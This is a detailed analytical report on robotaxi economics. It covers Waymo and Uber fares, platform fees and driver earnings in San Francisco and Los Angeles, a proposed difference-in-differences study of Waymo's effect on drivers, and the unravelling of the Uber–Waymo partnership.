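Waymo cost 31% more than Uber in April 2025 and about 13% more in early 2026. The gap narrowed by $2.61, mostly because Uber raised its price by $1.87, while Waymo cut its own by 74 cents.

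Tips may close the rest of the gap. App prices normally leave them out, and a Waymo has no driver to tip. A passenger who adds a 15% tip to the average Uber fare pays $20.09, which is more than the Waymo fare.

Tesla was much cheaper than any of them, at $8.17, but its cars had employees at the wheel and took 15 minutes to arrive. A small pilot's price is weak evidence of what a large driverless service would charge.

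Obi's figures are now most of a year old, and the price gap may well have widened again. If Uber used some of its insurance savings in California to hold down fares, as its finance chief's remarks suggest, Waymo will look more expensive by comparison than it did in January.

Waymo took 15% of bookings while charging more and arriving later, which suggests that its riders like something else about it, such as the privacy or the smoother driving. This should worry drivers more than a low price would, because Uber can match a discount but drivers can't offer a ride without a driver. Waymo would presumably take many more rides if it charged less.

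### Whether Waymo can afford to cut fares

The empty miles make each ride more expensive to provide. At Obi's average price, Waymo collected about $2.93 for every mile its cars drove in the second quarter and $2.41 in the third, assuming that fares hadn't changed and that Obi's trips were typical. The cars also need more human help when they drive more miles. Waymo's remote staff stepped in 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second.

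Given these numbers, the robotaxi fares of about $1 a mile that S&P Global forecasts look a long way off. With 47.9% of miles driven empty, a fare of $1 a mile would bring in 52 cents for each mile driven. A 4.25-mile ride would cost the passenger $4.25, less than a quarter of what Waymo charges now.

A cheaper car would help more modestly. If a $150,000 Jaguar lasts five years and gives 23 rides a day, the car alone costs about $3.57 a ride. A $50,000 successor would cost $1.19 a ride. The $2.38 saving would be about enough to close the gap with Uber's average price, but little more than half of the gap with Lyft's. These figures depend on keeping the cars busy, because halving the number of rides doubles the car's cost per ride.

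Waymo also still appears to be losing money. Alphabet reports its results together with those of other young businesses, and the group makes a loss. Sacra's *Waymo trades fares for demand* suggests that profitability depends on cheaper vehicles, and estimates Waymo's revenue at about $355 million a year in February 2026. That is less than $14 a ride at the 500,000 weekly rides Sacra assumes, but about $17 at the roughly 400,000 Waymo was actually giving that month, which is closer to Obi's price.

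Waymo could afford to undercut Uber before its own costs came down, if it thought the extra riders were worth it. It had just raised $16 billion, and taking $3 off every ride would cost about $78 million a year at 500,000 rides a week, or half a percent of that money.

The number of cars probably holds Waymo back. At rush hour, a lower fare would mostly attract riders Waymo has no car for, and would lengthen a wait that is already longer than Uber's. In the middle of the day or late on a weeknight, cars drive around empty, and another passenger costs Waymo little more than electricity and some wear. The more empty miles its cars drive, the more Waymo can gain from filling them with cheap off-peak rides. Full-time human drivers already wait longest for a fare during those hours.

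## Mid-2026: pay, hours and platform fees in the cities with robotaxis

Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the median fee that Uber and Lyft kept from each trip fell from $2.61 to $2.25 in the five American cities that have had robotaxis longest, according to Gridwise. The national median rose 19.2%, to $3.54.

As a share of the fare, the fee fell in all five cities:

| | Two-year change in the median platform fee rate |
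|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −12.9% |
| Austin | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | −28.7% |
| San Francisco | −46.3% |
| All five cities | −17.6% |
| National | +6.9% |

In San Francisco the rate went from 19.0% of the fare to 10.2%, and in Atlanta from 18.4% to 13.1%.

Average bonus pay in these cities also rose from $0.50 a trip in 2024 to $1.43 in 2026, an increase of 186%, compared with 41% nationally. Incentive pay, which Gridwise counts separately, fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Together they rose by $0.70 a trip, or about $1.09 an hour at the national average of 1.55 trips per hour. Drivers gain from this only if their base pay held up, and platforms can withdraw bonuses at any time.

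Gridwise's national figures show incentive pay rising over the two years, but its September 2025 report showed a 47% fall in the year to July 2025. Either the platforms nearly doubled incentive pay in the following year or Gridwise changed what it counts.

In San Francisco, the evidence fits fairly well with the idea that Waymo forced the platforms to compete harder and that the platforms, rather than their drivers, paid for it. This explanation fits poorly in Los Angeles.

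### Fees also fell where Uber sells Waymo's rides

In 2024 the median fee was 36 cents lower in the five robotaxi cities than nationally, and by 2026 it was $1.29 lower. The gap widened mostly because the national fee rose by 57 cents, while the fee in the robotaxi cities fell by 36 cents.

Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft* attributes the recent national rise partly to riders choosing more expensive cars. Premium rides rose from 14.0% to 20.1% of Uber's trips in two years, and from 6.1% to 8.8% of Lyft's. Waymo may have disrupted that shift in its own cities, since people willing to pay more than the ordinary Uber fare are the most likely to take a Waymo. The platforms would then have lost some of their most lucrative rides, and the median fee would have dropped even if they had charged the same fee on every remaining ride.

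Atlanta's result is the hardest for the competition theory to explain. Riders there book Waymo's cars through Uber, so Waymo isn't trying to undercut Uber, but the fee rate fell more than in any other city except San Francisco. Austin has the same arrangement, though Tesla's robotaxis compete with Uber there. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, where Waymo has its own app and takes about 15% of bookings, fee rates fell less.

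Uber might have cut its fees in Atlanta to keep enough drivers for the rides that robotaxis can't cover. In the New York simulation described by UCLA Anderson Review, the platform favours its robotaxis until service falls below a certain level, then favours its drivers to slow their departures. Taking a smaller fee would serve the same purpose. But Lyft may have cut its own fees to compete with Uber, or fees may have started falling before Waymo opened in Atlanta in June 2025.

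A smaller platform fee does not prove that drivers are better off. The Atlanta drivers' union reports that pay has fallen since Waymo arrived, though it has collected no hard data (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

### San Francisco's missing $1.46

The median ride in San Francisco cost $16.95 in both 2024 and 2026. The median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Since the rider paid the same, the $1.46 that the platforms gave up must have gone to drivers, insurers or the government. (Medians don't add up exactly, so this is approximate.)

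If drivers received all of the extra $1.46 per ride, it would explain their gain. Uber says insurance accounts for 31% of the average Californian fare, which would be about $5.25 of the $16.95. Subtracting that and the 2024 fee leaves $8.60 for the driver and taxes. Adding $1.46 would raise that amount by 17%, so drivers could have earned 16% more per quarter from the same number of rides.

A flat fare over two years is unusual, given that Uber's national median rose 10.3% in the second year alone. The flat fare also seems inconsistent with Obi's Bay Area price data, reported by The Rideshare Guy, in which prices rose 12% for Uber and 7% for Lyft between April 2025 and early 2026. The two findings could both be right if fares fell in the year before April 2025 or came back down in the spring of 2026. Obi's figures are also averages, which a few expensive rides can raise without moving the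 median.

### Why pay per quarter can rise while pay per hour falls

A driver's quarterly earnings are hourly pay multiplied by hours worked, so they can rise even when hourly pay falls. A driver who works 200 hours at $30 an hour earns $6,000. If hourly pay falls to $29 but the driver works 240 hours, earnings rise 16% to $6,960. Fuel and wear on the car would reduce that gain.

This may have happened in San Francisco. Hourly pay there fell 6.9% between July 2024 and July 2025, according to Gridwise's first report on robotaxi cities. It would have had to rise by about 25% over the following year to end up 16% above its 2024 level, but the national increase was 7.3%. If San Francisco matched that increase, hourly pay in mid-2026 was back at its mid-2024 level, and drivers earned 16% more by working 16% more hours.

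The gain probably came from both higher hourly pay and extra hours. San Francisco's fee cuts were far larger than those elsewhere, so its hourly pay may well have grown faster than the nation's. A single bad July is also an unreliable baseline. But hourly pay would have had to rise implausibly fast over the year to explain the whole gain without any extra hours.

The figure could also have risen because low-earning drivers quit. Suppose five drivers earn $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000 in a quarter. If the first one quits and the others earn the same as before, the average rises from $4,200 to $5,000 and the median from $4,000 to $5,000. No driver earns more, and the group's total earnings fall by $1,000.

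Casual drivers are the most likely to quit, and Gridwise's users probably include relatively few of them, so this effect is smaller but still present. Tracking the same drivers from 2024 to 2026 would remove most of it.

### Cheaper insurance and more riders

A California law, SB 371, made insurance cheaper for the platforms. Starting in January 2026, it cut the coverage they must buy against uninsured and underinsured motorists from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident.

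Gridwise's platform fee excludes insurance, so the law shouldn't reduce the fee directly. If anything, the law should raise it, because a platform that spends less on insurance and changes nothing else keeps more money. Gridwise lists a fall of more than 5% in insurance costs per trip among the likely reasons that fees rose nationally. In San Francisco the fee fell sharply even though insurance got cheaper, so the platforms seem to have given up more than the drop in the fee alone suggests.

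Cheaper insurance also makes the numbers harder to reconcile. If insurance had fallen by $1 per ride, with the fare unchanged and the platforms taking $1.46 less, another $2.46 per ride would have been left for drivers and taxes, an increase of about 29%. But drivers earned only 16% more per quarter. They may have each given about 10% fewer rides, or insurance may have fallen by much less than $1.

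Another possibility is that the fee didn't fall as far as it seems. Gridwise estimates insurance costs, and if its estimate for San Francisco was still too high after the law changed, it would have counted some of what the platforms kept as insurance and understated the fee. An error of $1 would account for two-thirds of the $1.46. Knowing when the fee fell would help test this, since SB 371 could not explain a fall that was mostly complete by the end of 2025.

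But the same law covers Los Angeles, where insurance makes up a larger share of fares and the savings should therefore be larger. The fee rate there barely changed. Insurance might explain part of San Francisco's fall, but it can't easily explain why that fall was 14 times as large as the one in Los Angeles.

Higher demand explains drivers' earnings better than it explains the fee. *The economics of self-driving taxis* (2025) argues that robotaxis raised overall demand for taxis in San Francisco. Uber's rides from the city grew by about 11% between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, judging by its payments into the state's accessibility fund. If the number of drivers had stayed the same, they would have averaged about 11% more Uber rides each, which could account for most of the 16%.

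Yet a platform can normally keep more of the fare when drivers are busy and riders are eager, so those conditions don't explain why it would accept half. Uber also reported rapid growth in Los Angeles, where drivers seem to have done badly.

The platform fee does seem to be smaller in San Francisco, though the difference may be overstated, and competition remains the best explanation for it. The 16% is much weaker evidence, because longer hours, driver departures and a growing market could each account for a good part of it.

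### Drivers in Los Angeles work less and earn less

Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to the Gridwise analysis that Tidmarsh reported in October 2026. The platforms did little to offset the loss. If the platform fee had been 15% of an $18 fare, reducing that fee by 3.3% would save the driver about 9 cents a ride.

Ride-hail drivers choose their own hours, and they drive less when they decide that another hour isn't worth it. Hourly pay in Los Angeles had already fallen 3.7% in the year to the end of 2025. A fall in pay followed by a fall in hours is roughly what the free-entry argument predicts after a loss of trips.

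Waymo may not have been the reason. Its rides in Los Angeles County equal perhaps 5% of the number human drivers provide, so drivers lost at most about 5% of their rides, or between 2% and 3% if half of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber or Lyft. If total pay in Los Angeles fell by much more than that, lost passengers alone can't explain it.

Uber says its trips in Los Angeles grew much faster than in the rest of the country, which suggests a different cause. If human drivers are giving more rides in total while the typical driver works less, there must be more drivers. That would leave less work for each driver even without Waymo. But Uber is only part of the market, and some of its growth may have come from riders switching from Lyft.

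Gig workers' earnings also fell in many places without robotaxis. In 2025 they fell in 12 of 15 major American metropolitan areas, according to The Rideshare Guy, and Waymo was carrying the public in at most six of them. These figures include delivery workers, whom Waymo hardly affects, so they are weak evidence about ride-hail pay in particular, though they do make a bad year in Los Angeles less unusual.

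### Who paid for Waymo's growth

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in March that robotaxis weren't eliminating human jobs, according to Fortune (2026). By July, a Waymo representative had conceded at a public hearing in Washington, DC, that there would be losses, "like with any other technological shift". The representative added that the platforms controlled drivers' earnings and took a significant share for themselves. Uber's representative replied, in effect, that its drivers at least spend their money in the city, while robotaxi profits go elsewhere. *Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!* (Denning, 2026) describes the exchange.

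The national trend supports Waymo's point, since the median fee rose by 19% in two years. The point is weaker in San Francisco, where the platforms' share has nearly halved, quite possibly because of Waymo.

A rough account of the two Californian cities can be put together from the ride estimates for March 2026. Assume that half of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have gone with a human driver, that the driver would have grossed $11.75 for the ride, and that every dollar of lower fees reached drivers:

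| Per week | San Francisco | Los Angeles County |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven rides | 710,000 | 2.3 million |
| Pay that drivers lost on rides that went to Waymo | $0.7 million to $1.2 million | $0.7 million |
| Most that drivers could have gained from lower fees | $1.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Net effect on drivers' gross pay | between a $0.1 million loss and a $0.3 million gain | $0.5 million loss |

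On these assumptions, San Francisco's drivers as a group came out about even, and the platforms bore nearly all of the loss from Waymo's growth. Los Angeles drivers lost about 2% of their gross pay. Every number in the table is uncertain, and the calculation attributes fee cuts to Waymo that may have had other causes. The table still shows that the fee cut in San Francisco is about as large as the loss it would have to offset.

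The gains didn't necessarily go to the drivers who lost out. A driver who quit in 2025, for example, got none of the 2026 bonuses. Platforms also often tie bonuses to a set number of rides, which favours people who drive a lot.

Riders also benefited. If San Francisco's median fare had risen 14.2%, as Uber's average national price did over the two years, it would have reached $19.36. Riders paid $2.41 less than that, a larger amount than the platforms gave up in fees. Cheaper insurance presumably accounted for some of the difference, but if competition from Waymo held fares down, it also kept drivers from earning a share of higher fares.

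There is good evidence that paying drivers more can bring in enough extra business to cover the cost, so the platforms may not have sacrificed anything. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examines a change Lyft made to how it paid drivers and what it told them about their earnings. Drivers became more active, and riders responded by opening the app more often and completing more of the rides they requested. Drivers benefited, and Lyft's earnings didn't fall.

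In San Francisco, the platforms' fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a ride, so they would need 89% more rides to collect the same total. Uber grew only 11% over three quarters. Unless the fee figure is badly wrong, the platforms gave up substantial fee revenue.

### What Allon and Wells think the data can show

Gad Allon, a professor at the Wharton School, and Katie Wells, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, argue that the direction in which automation is pushing the work is visible, but that measuring the current scale of the damage and how it falls on different workers requires more detailed data. Sahara, who reports their views, notes that public data don't cover drivers' trips, hours, utilisation and net hourly pay for the same areas as Waymo's share of bookings.

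They are right about the scale. A 15% share of bookings in an area of unknown size can't be turned into a number of lost jobs, and the calculation above needed a guess at nearly every step. Even the direction of the effect is clear only for the amount of work. Human drivers in San Francisco almost certainly give fewer rides than they would have without Waymo. It is unclear whether those still driving earn more or less per hour because of Waymo, and the fee cuts make it possible that they earn more.

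In the New York simulation, service fell by about 5% around Times Square and 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island, as robotaxis replaced drivers. Drivers' losses would presumably vary by neighbourhood as well, and a citywide average would not show the differences.

### How a study could isolate Waymo's effect

No published study appears to have estimated the causal effect of Waymo's arrival on drivers' pay. The Lyft paper, which covers 47 million rides, is a good model for one. Because Lyft made its change in some places before others, the paper could use difference-in-differences, as the taxi study by Berger and colleagues did. It also compares areas on either side of a geographic border.

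Waymo's expansion offers the same opportunity. Its cars stay inside a mapped service area, which the company has enlarged many times on known dates. A study would use drivers' records from before an expansion to identify those who did most of their trips in the new territory. It would then follow them for a year or so, along with a comparison group of drivers who had worked mainly outside that territory.

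Suppose the exposed drivers netted $600 a week before the expansion and $530 after it, while the comparison group went from $580 to $560. The exposed drivers lost $70, but $20 of that seems to reflect something that affected both groups. The estimated effect of Waymo is therefore a loss of $50 a week.

The study needs to group drivers by where they used to work, because grouping them by where they drive now would count those who left Waymo's territory as unaffected. It also has to keep drivers who quit in the sample, recording their driving income as zero and, ideally, what they earn elsewhere. It needs records from both Uber and Lyft, because in Lyft's records alone, a driver who switched to Uber would look like one who had quit.

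Drivers who move also distort the comparison, because they compete with drivers in the comparison group. If this competition lowers that group's earnings by $10 a week, then Waymo indirectly caused half of the $20 fall outside the boundary, and the true loss is $60. Using comparison areas farther away would reduce this error, but those areas are less similar to the one Waymo serves.

Bonuses cause the opposite error. If Uber responds to Waymo by paying every driver in the city another $15 a week, both groups get the money, so the study would find the same $50 loss and miss the $15. A boundary comparison is therefore a good measure of how Waymo affects drivers in one area relative to their neighbours, but a poor measure of its effect on the whole city. Since the platforms' response in San Francisco seems to have been large, researchers would need to compare cities as well.

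In the Lyft study's preliminary estimates, rides showed increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling both drivers and ride requests more than doubles the number of completed rides. A city that lost a tenth of its drivers and a tenth of its requests would therefore lose more than a tenth of its rides. The remaining drivers would be less busy than the free-entry argument assumes, and their hourly pay might never fully recover. The gains from scale in the Lyft study were concentrated in a few very busy areas, the kind of place where Waymo tends to start.

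Waymo also chooses where to expand. If it picks areas where demand is already growing, drivers there would have done better than others anyway, and the comparison would understate the harm. Comparing areas it entered early with areas it entered a year later reduces this bias, since Waymo evidently found both attractive. The records should also begin well before each opening, because some drivers may quit or put off replacing a car as soon as they hear that robotaxis are coming.

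The number of drivers needed to detect a loss in pay depends on the size of the loss. If a driver's pay typically changes by 40% from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, detecting a 10% loss, which is plausible for San Francisco, would take about 250 drivers in each group. Detecting a 2.5% loss, closer to what one would expect in Los Angeles, would take about 4,000 in each. Gridwise could probably detect the larger loss with the drivers it already tracks. Detecting the smaller one would be easier with the platforms' own records, which Uber has shared with economists before.

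With the CPUC's records of Uber and Lyft trips in California, researchers could account for drivers who use both apps. But the records don't show what drivers spend on fuel and repairs, so researchers would still have to estimate net pay from the miles driven, including those between rides.

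## Uber and Lyft, 2023 to 2026: from selling Waymo's rides to competing with it

Uber and Lyft don't own most of the cars their customers ride in, so a robotaxi company with cars but few customers looked like a useful partner. Waymo had sued Uber in 2017, accusing it of using stolen trade secrets, and they settled a year later. But in May 2023 they agreed to put some of Waymo's cars on Uber's app in Phoenix. Uber later became the only seller of Waymo's rides in Austin and Atlanta, and Lyft took on a smaller role in Nashville.

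### Who does what in each city

The Phoenix deal was a small commitment for both companies. Waymo and Uber agreed on a fixed number of cars for rides and local deliveries, and people could still book a Waymo through Waymo's own app. By September 2024, the cars had carried tens of thousands of Uber's customers. Even if they had taken 100,000 rides over 11 months, that would average about 2,000 a week, compared with the more than 100,000 a week Waymo was giving across all its cities.

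Uber has a much larger role in Austin, where the service began on 4 March 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and in Atlanta, where it began that June. Uber matches riders with cars, and it cleans and repairs the cars with a partner company called Avomo. Waymo runs the driving software and handles roadside assistance and some rider support. Riders request an ordinary Uber, such as an UberX, and may get a Waymo. Uber presumably sets the price, since riders see it before Uber assigns a car.

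Under an agreement announced in September 2025, Lyft's fleet subsidiary, Flexdrive, looks after Waymo's cars in Nashville. Waymo keeps most of the contact with riders, who book through its app at first, with Lyft's app to follow.

| | Phoenix, 2023 to 2026 | Austin and Atlanta, from 2025 | Nashville, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the cars | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |
| Cleaning and repairs | Waymo and its contractors | Uber and Avomo | Lyft |
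| Where riders book | Waymo's app or Uber's | Uber's app only | Waymo's app first, then also Lyft's |
| Who sets the price | Presumably each company in its own app | Presumably Uber | Presumably each company in its own app |
| Who has the customer | Whichever company took the booking | Uber | Mostly Waymo |

The companies haven't published how they divide the money. Lyft presumably earns a fee for servicing the cars, regardless of how people book them. Uber collects the fares in Austin and Atlanta and pays Waymo out of them, but it matters a great deal whether Uber pays per ride or per car.

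Suppose a car gives 23 rides in a day at $17 each, bringing in $391. If Uber pays Waymo 70% of every fare, it keeps $117 to cover its own costs. On a day with only 12 rides, it keeps $61. If Uber instead pays Waymo a flat $270 a day for the car, it keeps $121 on the busy day but loses $66 on the slow one. Under a flat payment, Uber would bear the cost of idle cars, much as drivers bear the cost of waiting for rides.

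### How the Uber partnership weakened

Since opening in Atlanta, Waymo hasn't announced any new city where Uber will sell its rides. By July 2026, it had expanded its own app to six more cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. In December 2025, Uber launched a robotaxi service in Dallas with another supplier, Avride, and Waymo announced four new markets the same day. In *The Thriller in the Big D*, the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy took this as evidence that the partnership was failing.

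The Phoenix agreement expired in May 2026, and neither company announced it. Riders noticed that the cars were gone from Uber's app, and both companies confirmed the split in late June (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*). Waymo moved the cars back into its own Phoenix fleet, and Uber said it was preparing to offer another company's robotaxis there.

In July the Financial Times reported that Waymo had discussed leaving the Austin and Atlanta agreements too. *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026) summarises the complaints on each side. Waymo was unhappy with how clean the cars were and how Uber routed them. Uber said Waymo had supplied too few cars and that they became unavailable in bad weather. Uber also objected to what it called "unsustainable financial terms", according to Mandayam and Rooprai, who covered the report for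 Reuters.

Each company was mostly complaining about the jobs the other had agreed to do. Uber was responsible for cleaning and dispatch, while Waymo controlled the driving software and decided how many cars to supply. In their 2024 announcement, the companies said the fleet would grow to "hundreds over time", but by September 2025 there were just over 100 cars in Austin and dozens in Atlanta. If Uber was paying for depots large enough for hundreds of cars, or owed Waymo a flat amount for each car, a small fleet and bad-weather shutdowns would have cost it money directly.

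The safety incidents are harder to blame on one company. In May 2026, dozens of Waymo cars blocked a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, and the newspaper's unnamed sources blamed Uber's routing. Uber may well have sent too many cars to the same place, but Waymo's software drove them there and failed to get them out. In December 2025, Uber had contacted Waymo after Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin. That looks like a failure of Waymo's software, since Uber doesn't control how the cars respond to a bus.

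The companies also backed different approaches to robotaxi laws. Uber denied that it was trying to slow the technology down.

### What happens in 2028

Waymo has told Uber that it will take bookings through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028, the earliest date their contract allows. The contract runs until May 2028, so riders should be able to book a Waymo through either app for at least four months. Vimal reports that Waymo wants an arrangement like the one in Nashville, at least at first, but hasn't ruled out a complete separation.

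The exclusivity also bound Uber. An Uber spokesperson said ending it would let Uber offer other companies' robotaxis in the two cities, as Popa (2026) also says in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*. Investors cared more about what Uber was losing, and its shares closed 4.3% lower on the day of the report.

In November, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, explained the decision to Bloomberg. She said booking through Uber was "a little bit of a crapshoot" because riders couldn't know whether a Waymo would come, and that Waymo wanted its own relationship with them. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quotes the interview at length, but its headline overstates the split. Uber plans to keep offering Waymo's cars for as long as the two companies have an agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin,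 Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026).

Uber replied that Waymo itself had decided against a filter that would let people request only a robotaxi, according to Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026). If so, Mawakana was criticising a problem Waymo had helped create. The decision may have been sensible, because with so few cars the filter would often have left people with a long wait or no ride.

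The uncertainty annoys riders and wastes drivers' time. In Atlanta, some people cancel one human driver after another until Uber sends a Waymo, turning down as many as 20, according to The Rideshare Guy. If 20 is typical, the chance of getting a Waymo on any one request is about 1 in 21. Each canceled driver may have already set off for the pickup, possibly for no pay.

### The case that Uber and Lyft are in trouble

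A person who opens Waymo's app first may never see Uber's price, and Uber loses the chance to sell that person anything else. Uber told investors in November 2025 that customers who use more than one of its services spend three times as much as those who use only one, and that it keeps 35% more of them. The extra services don't necessarily cause all of that spending, because heavy users are more likely to try several services. But Uber could still lose some food orders when it loses a regular rider.

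Competition can also reduce what the platforms earn from the riders they keep. In San Francisco, where Waymo is strongest, Gridwise found that the median platform fee had fallen by nearly half in two years. Having fewer riders would make matching riders with drivers less efficient, especially in dense city centres, where the platforms gain most from scale.

The Road to Autonomy argues that the worst outcome for Uber would be for both Waymo and Tesla to sell their rides without it. Uber would then have to rely on smaller robotaxi companies that might need help paying for their cars. In *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for Morningstar, Szumski (2026) similarly argues that Uber is better off when partners own the cars, and that Waymo's decision to enter new cities alone makes Uber more likely to have to finance them itself.

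Uber could afford thousands of robotaxis. At $150,000 each, 2,000 would cost $300 million. In a recent 12-month period, Uber generated $9.7 billion in free cash flow, the money left after running the business and investing in it. Serving a tenth of the 3.6 billion rides Americans took in 2024 would take about 43,000 cars, each giving 23 rides a day. Those cars would cost $6.4 billion at $150,000 each, or $2.1 billion at $50,000 each, not including depots and chargers. Zuowski reported in April that Uber was considering a $10 billion robotaxi investment.

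The bigger worry is the return Uber would earn on that money. If it misjudged demand or bought cars whose software fell behind Waymo's, it would bear the loss itself.

### The case that Waymo and its rivals need them

Robotaxis have to stay busy to pay for themselves, and Uber and Lyft already have the riders. The Road to Autonomy's *Uber’s Costly Pivot to Challenge Waymo’s Dominance* argues that Waymo has no demand problem and can grow without Uber. That became harder to believe when Waymo's empty miles in California jumped in the third quarter of 2026, because an outside app could probably have filled some of those cars.

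Whether Waymo would benefit from listing its cars on another company's app depends on how many of its own customers would switch to that app. Suppose a Waymo gives 23 rides a day through Waymo's app at $19.69 each. Listing the car on Uber adds three quiet-hour rides at $12, and Uber keeps 20%. Waymo gains $28.80 a day, before electricity and wear. But each existing rider who starts booking through Uber costs Waymo 20% of the fare, or $3.94. If seven of the 23 switch, Waymo loses nearly all of the gain.

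It makes sense for a little-known robotaxi company to use Uber and then leave once people look for its cars by name. Waymo seems to have reached that point. Mawakana said Waymo partnered early on because it lacked scale, and that riders who knew its app from San Francisco wanted to use it in other cities too.

Human drivers give the platforms a second advantage. A platform with both robotaxis and human drivers can use robotaxis for steady demand and leave the peaks to people, so fewer robotaxis sit idle. This advantage is strong for the next few years but weakens as robotaxis get cheaper, because idle ones then cost less. Uber also covers about 95% of the American population, whereas Waymo is in 14 cities.

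Uber's third argument is that other robotaxi makers will need its app even if Waymo doesn't. It has signed up many of them, though some are keeping the option to operate without it. Zoox, which Amazon owns, agreed to put its robotaxis on Uber but will also run its own app in the same cities, as Waymo did in Phoenix.

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought robotaxis would have almost no effect on Uber's growth through 2027. According to The Rideshare Guy, they estimated that even a million Waymo rides a week would make up 1.2% of American ride-hailing and reduce Uber's annual bookings growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Waymo will almost certainly miss its 2026 target of a million weekly rides, so the near-term estimate looks safe. It is less useful for judging the 2030s, which account for much of the value of a company like Uber.

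### What the latest results can and can't test

Bookings grew at both Uber and Lyft in the third quarter of 2026. Uber's gross bookings, which include food deliveries, rose 20% to $59.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Szumski puts growth in ride bookings alone at 18%. Lyft's bookings rose 17% to $5.6 billion, and it had a record number of riders, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lyft Q3 2026* (2026).

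But these totals would barely change if Waymo took a large share of rides in one city. Uber's San Francisco rides bring in about $111 million a quarter, based on its average Bay Area price, compared with just under $30 billion for its rides worldwide. Without the San Francisco rides, Uber's total ride bookings would have grown by about 17.6% instead of 18%.

Lyft is more exposed than Uber because it is smaller and does a larger share of its business in the United States. The earlier estimates of Lyft's rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles County, priced at its Bay Area average, come to about $184 million a quarter, or 3.3% of its bookings. The same calculation for Uber gives 1.6% of its ride bookings. If Waymo took 25% of those rides from both companies, Lyft would lose about 0.8% of its bookings and Uber about 0.4% of its ride bookings. Either loss would be hard to see in a quarter with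 growth of 17% or 18%.

Lyft's growth also slightly overstates how much its older business grew. Lyft bought FreeNow, a European taxi app, at the end of July 2025, so FreeNow contributed to all three months of the 2026 quarter but only two months of the earlier one.

Lyft reported a net loss of $9.7 million for the quarter because it had set aside $117.9 million for legal, tax and regulatory matters, not because of Waymo. Without that charge, its operating loss of $19.4 million would have been an operating profit of about $98 million.

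Uber's revenue rose only 10%, half as fast as its bookings, so revenue's share of bookings fell from about 27% to just under 25% in a year. Lower platform fees could explain this, but so could cheaper insurance, a shift towards deliveries or a change in accounting. Uber's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, rose from about 4.6% of bookings to 5.0%. If competition is reducing Uber's fees in a few cities, the company is more than making up for it elsewhere.

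Uber expects bookings to grow by another 18% to 22% in the fourth quarter, so it evidently doesn't foresee a sudden loss of riders. Szumski expects growth in rides to slow in the long run and still treats robotaxis as a major uncertainty.

The evidence for individual cities is mostly executives' remarks. In November 2025 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that growth in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was more than twice that in the rest of the country, which supports Uber's claim that robotaxis enlarge the market. Molla reports in *Uber says it's doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles* that Khosrowshahi also said drivers' earnings in those cities had outpaced those elsewhere.

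In Gridwise's data, by contrast, hourly pay in Phoenix and Austin fell in the year to July 2025. Both accounts could be right if Khosrowshahi meant total earnings and drivers were working longer hours. But Uber was selling Waymo's rides in these cities, so Uber's rapid growth in San Francisco and Los Angeles in mid-2026 is better evidence that it can compete with Waymo, although cheaper insurance helped there.

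### The robotaxis that Uber and Lyft are adding

Uber said in November 2025 that it expected to have robotaxis in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, with Dallas, London, Los Angeles, Munich and the San Francisco Bay Area among the places it planned to add in 2026 and 2027, according to TheFly. By February 2026 it was talking about as many as 15 cities by the end of the year. Its suppliers include:

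- **Avride, in Dallas.** At its launch in December 2025 the service covered nine square miles, and the cars still had safety drivers.
- **Lucid and Nuro, in the San Francisco Bay Area.** Lucid makes the car and Nuro the driving software. Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) describes plans for a test fleet of more than 100, with public rides to start in 2026.
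- **Wayve, in London.** Uber owns and runs the cars, and Wayve supplies the software, according to Nachez (2026), in *Robotaxi in London*. Uber opened a list for interested riders in June 2026, with plans to keep a safety operator on board.
- **Zoox, in Las Vegas and Los Angeles.** The companies planned to start in Las Vegas in summer 2026 and in Los Angeles by mid-2027.

Uber has also arranged to offer Baidu's robotaxis in Dubai, and to test Nissan cars with Wayve's software in Tokyo.

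The robotaxi fleets on Uber's app are small. Uber expects to have 700 robotaxis on the app at the end of 2026, presumably including Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta. Spread over 10 to 15 cities, that is about 50 to 70 per city. Waymo has roughly 4,000 in 14 cities, or nearly 290 per city. Uber plans to have more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). That would be about half the size of Waymo's present fleet.

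Lyft is also adding robotaxi suppliers. In 2025 it began offering May Mobility's robotaxis in Atlanta, at first with an employee in the car. It also announced plans to offer Baidu's robotaxis in Germany and Britain, and cars in Dallas that would use Mobileye's software and that the Japanese company Marubeni would own. Lyft has $1.31 billion in cash and less money than Uber to spend on cars, so having other companies own them suits it. Its work in Nashville also lets it earn money from robotaxis even when riders don't use its app.

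### What these fleets mean for drivers

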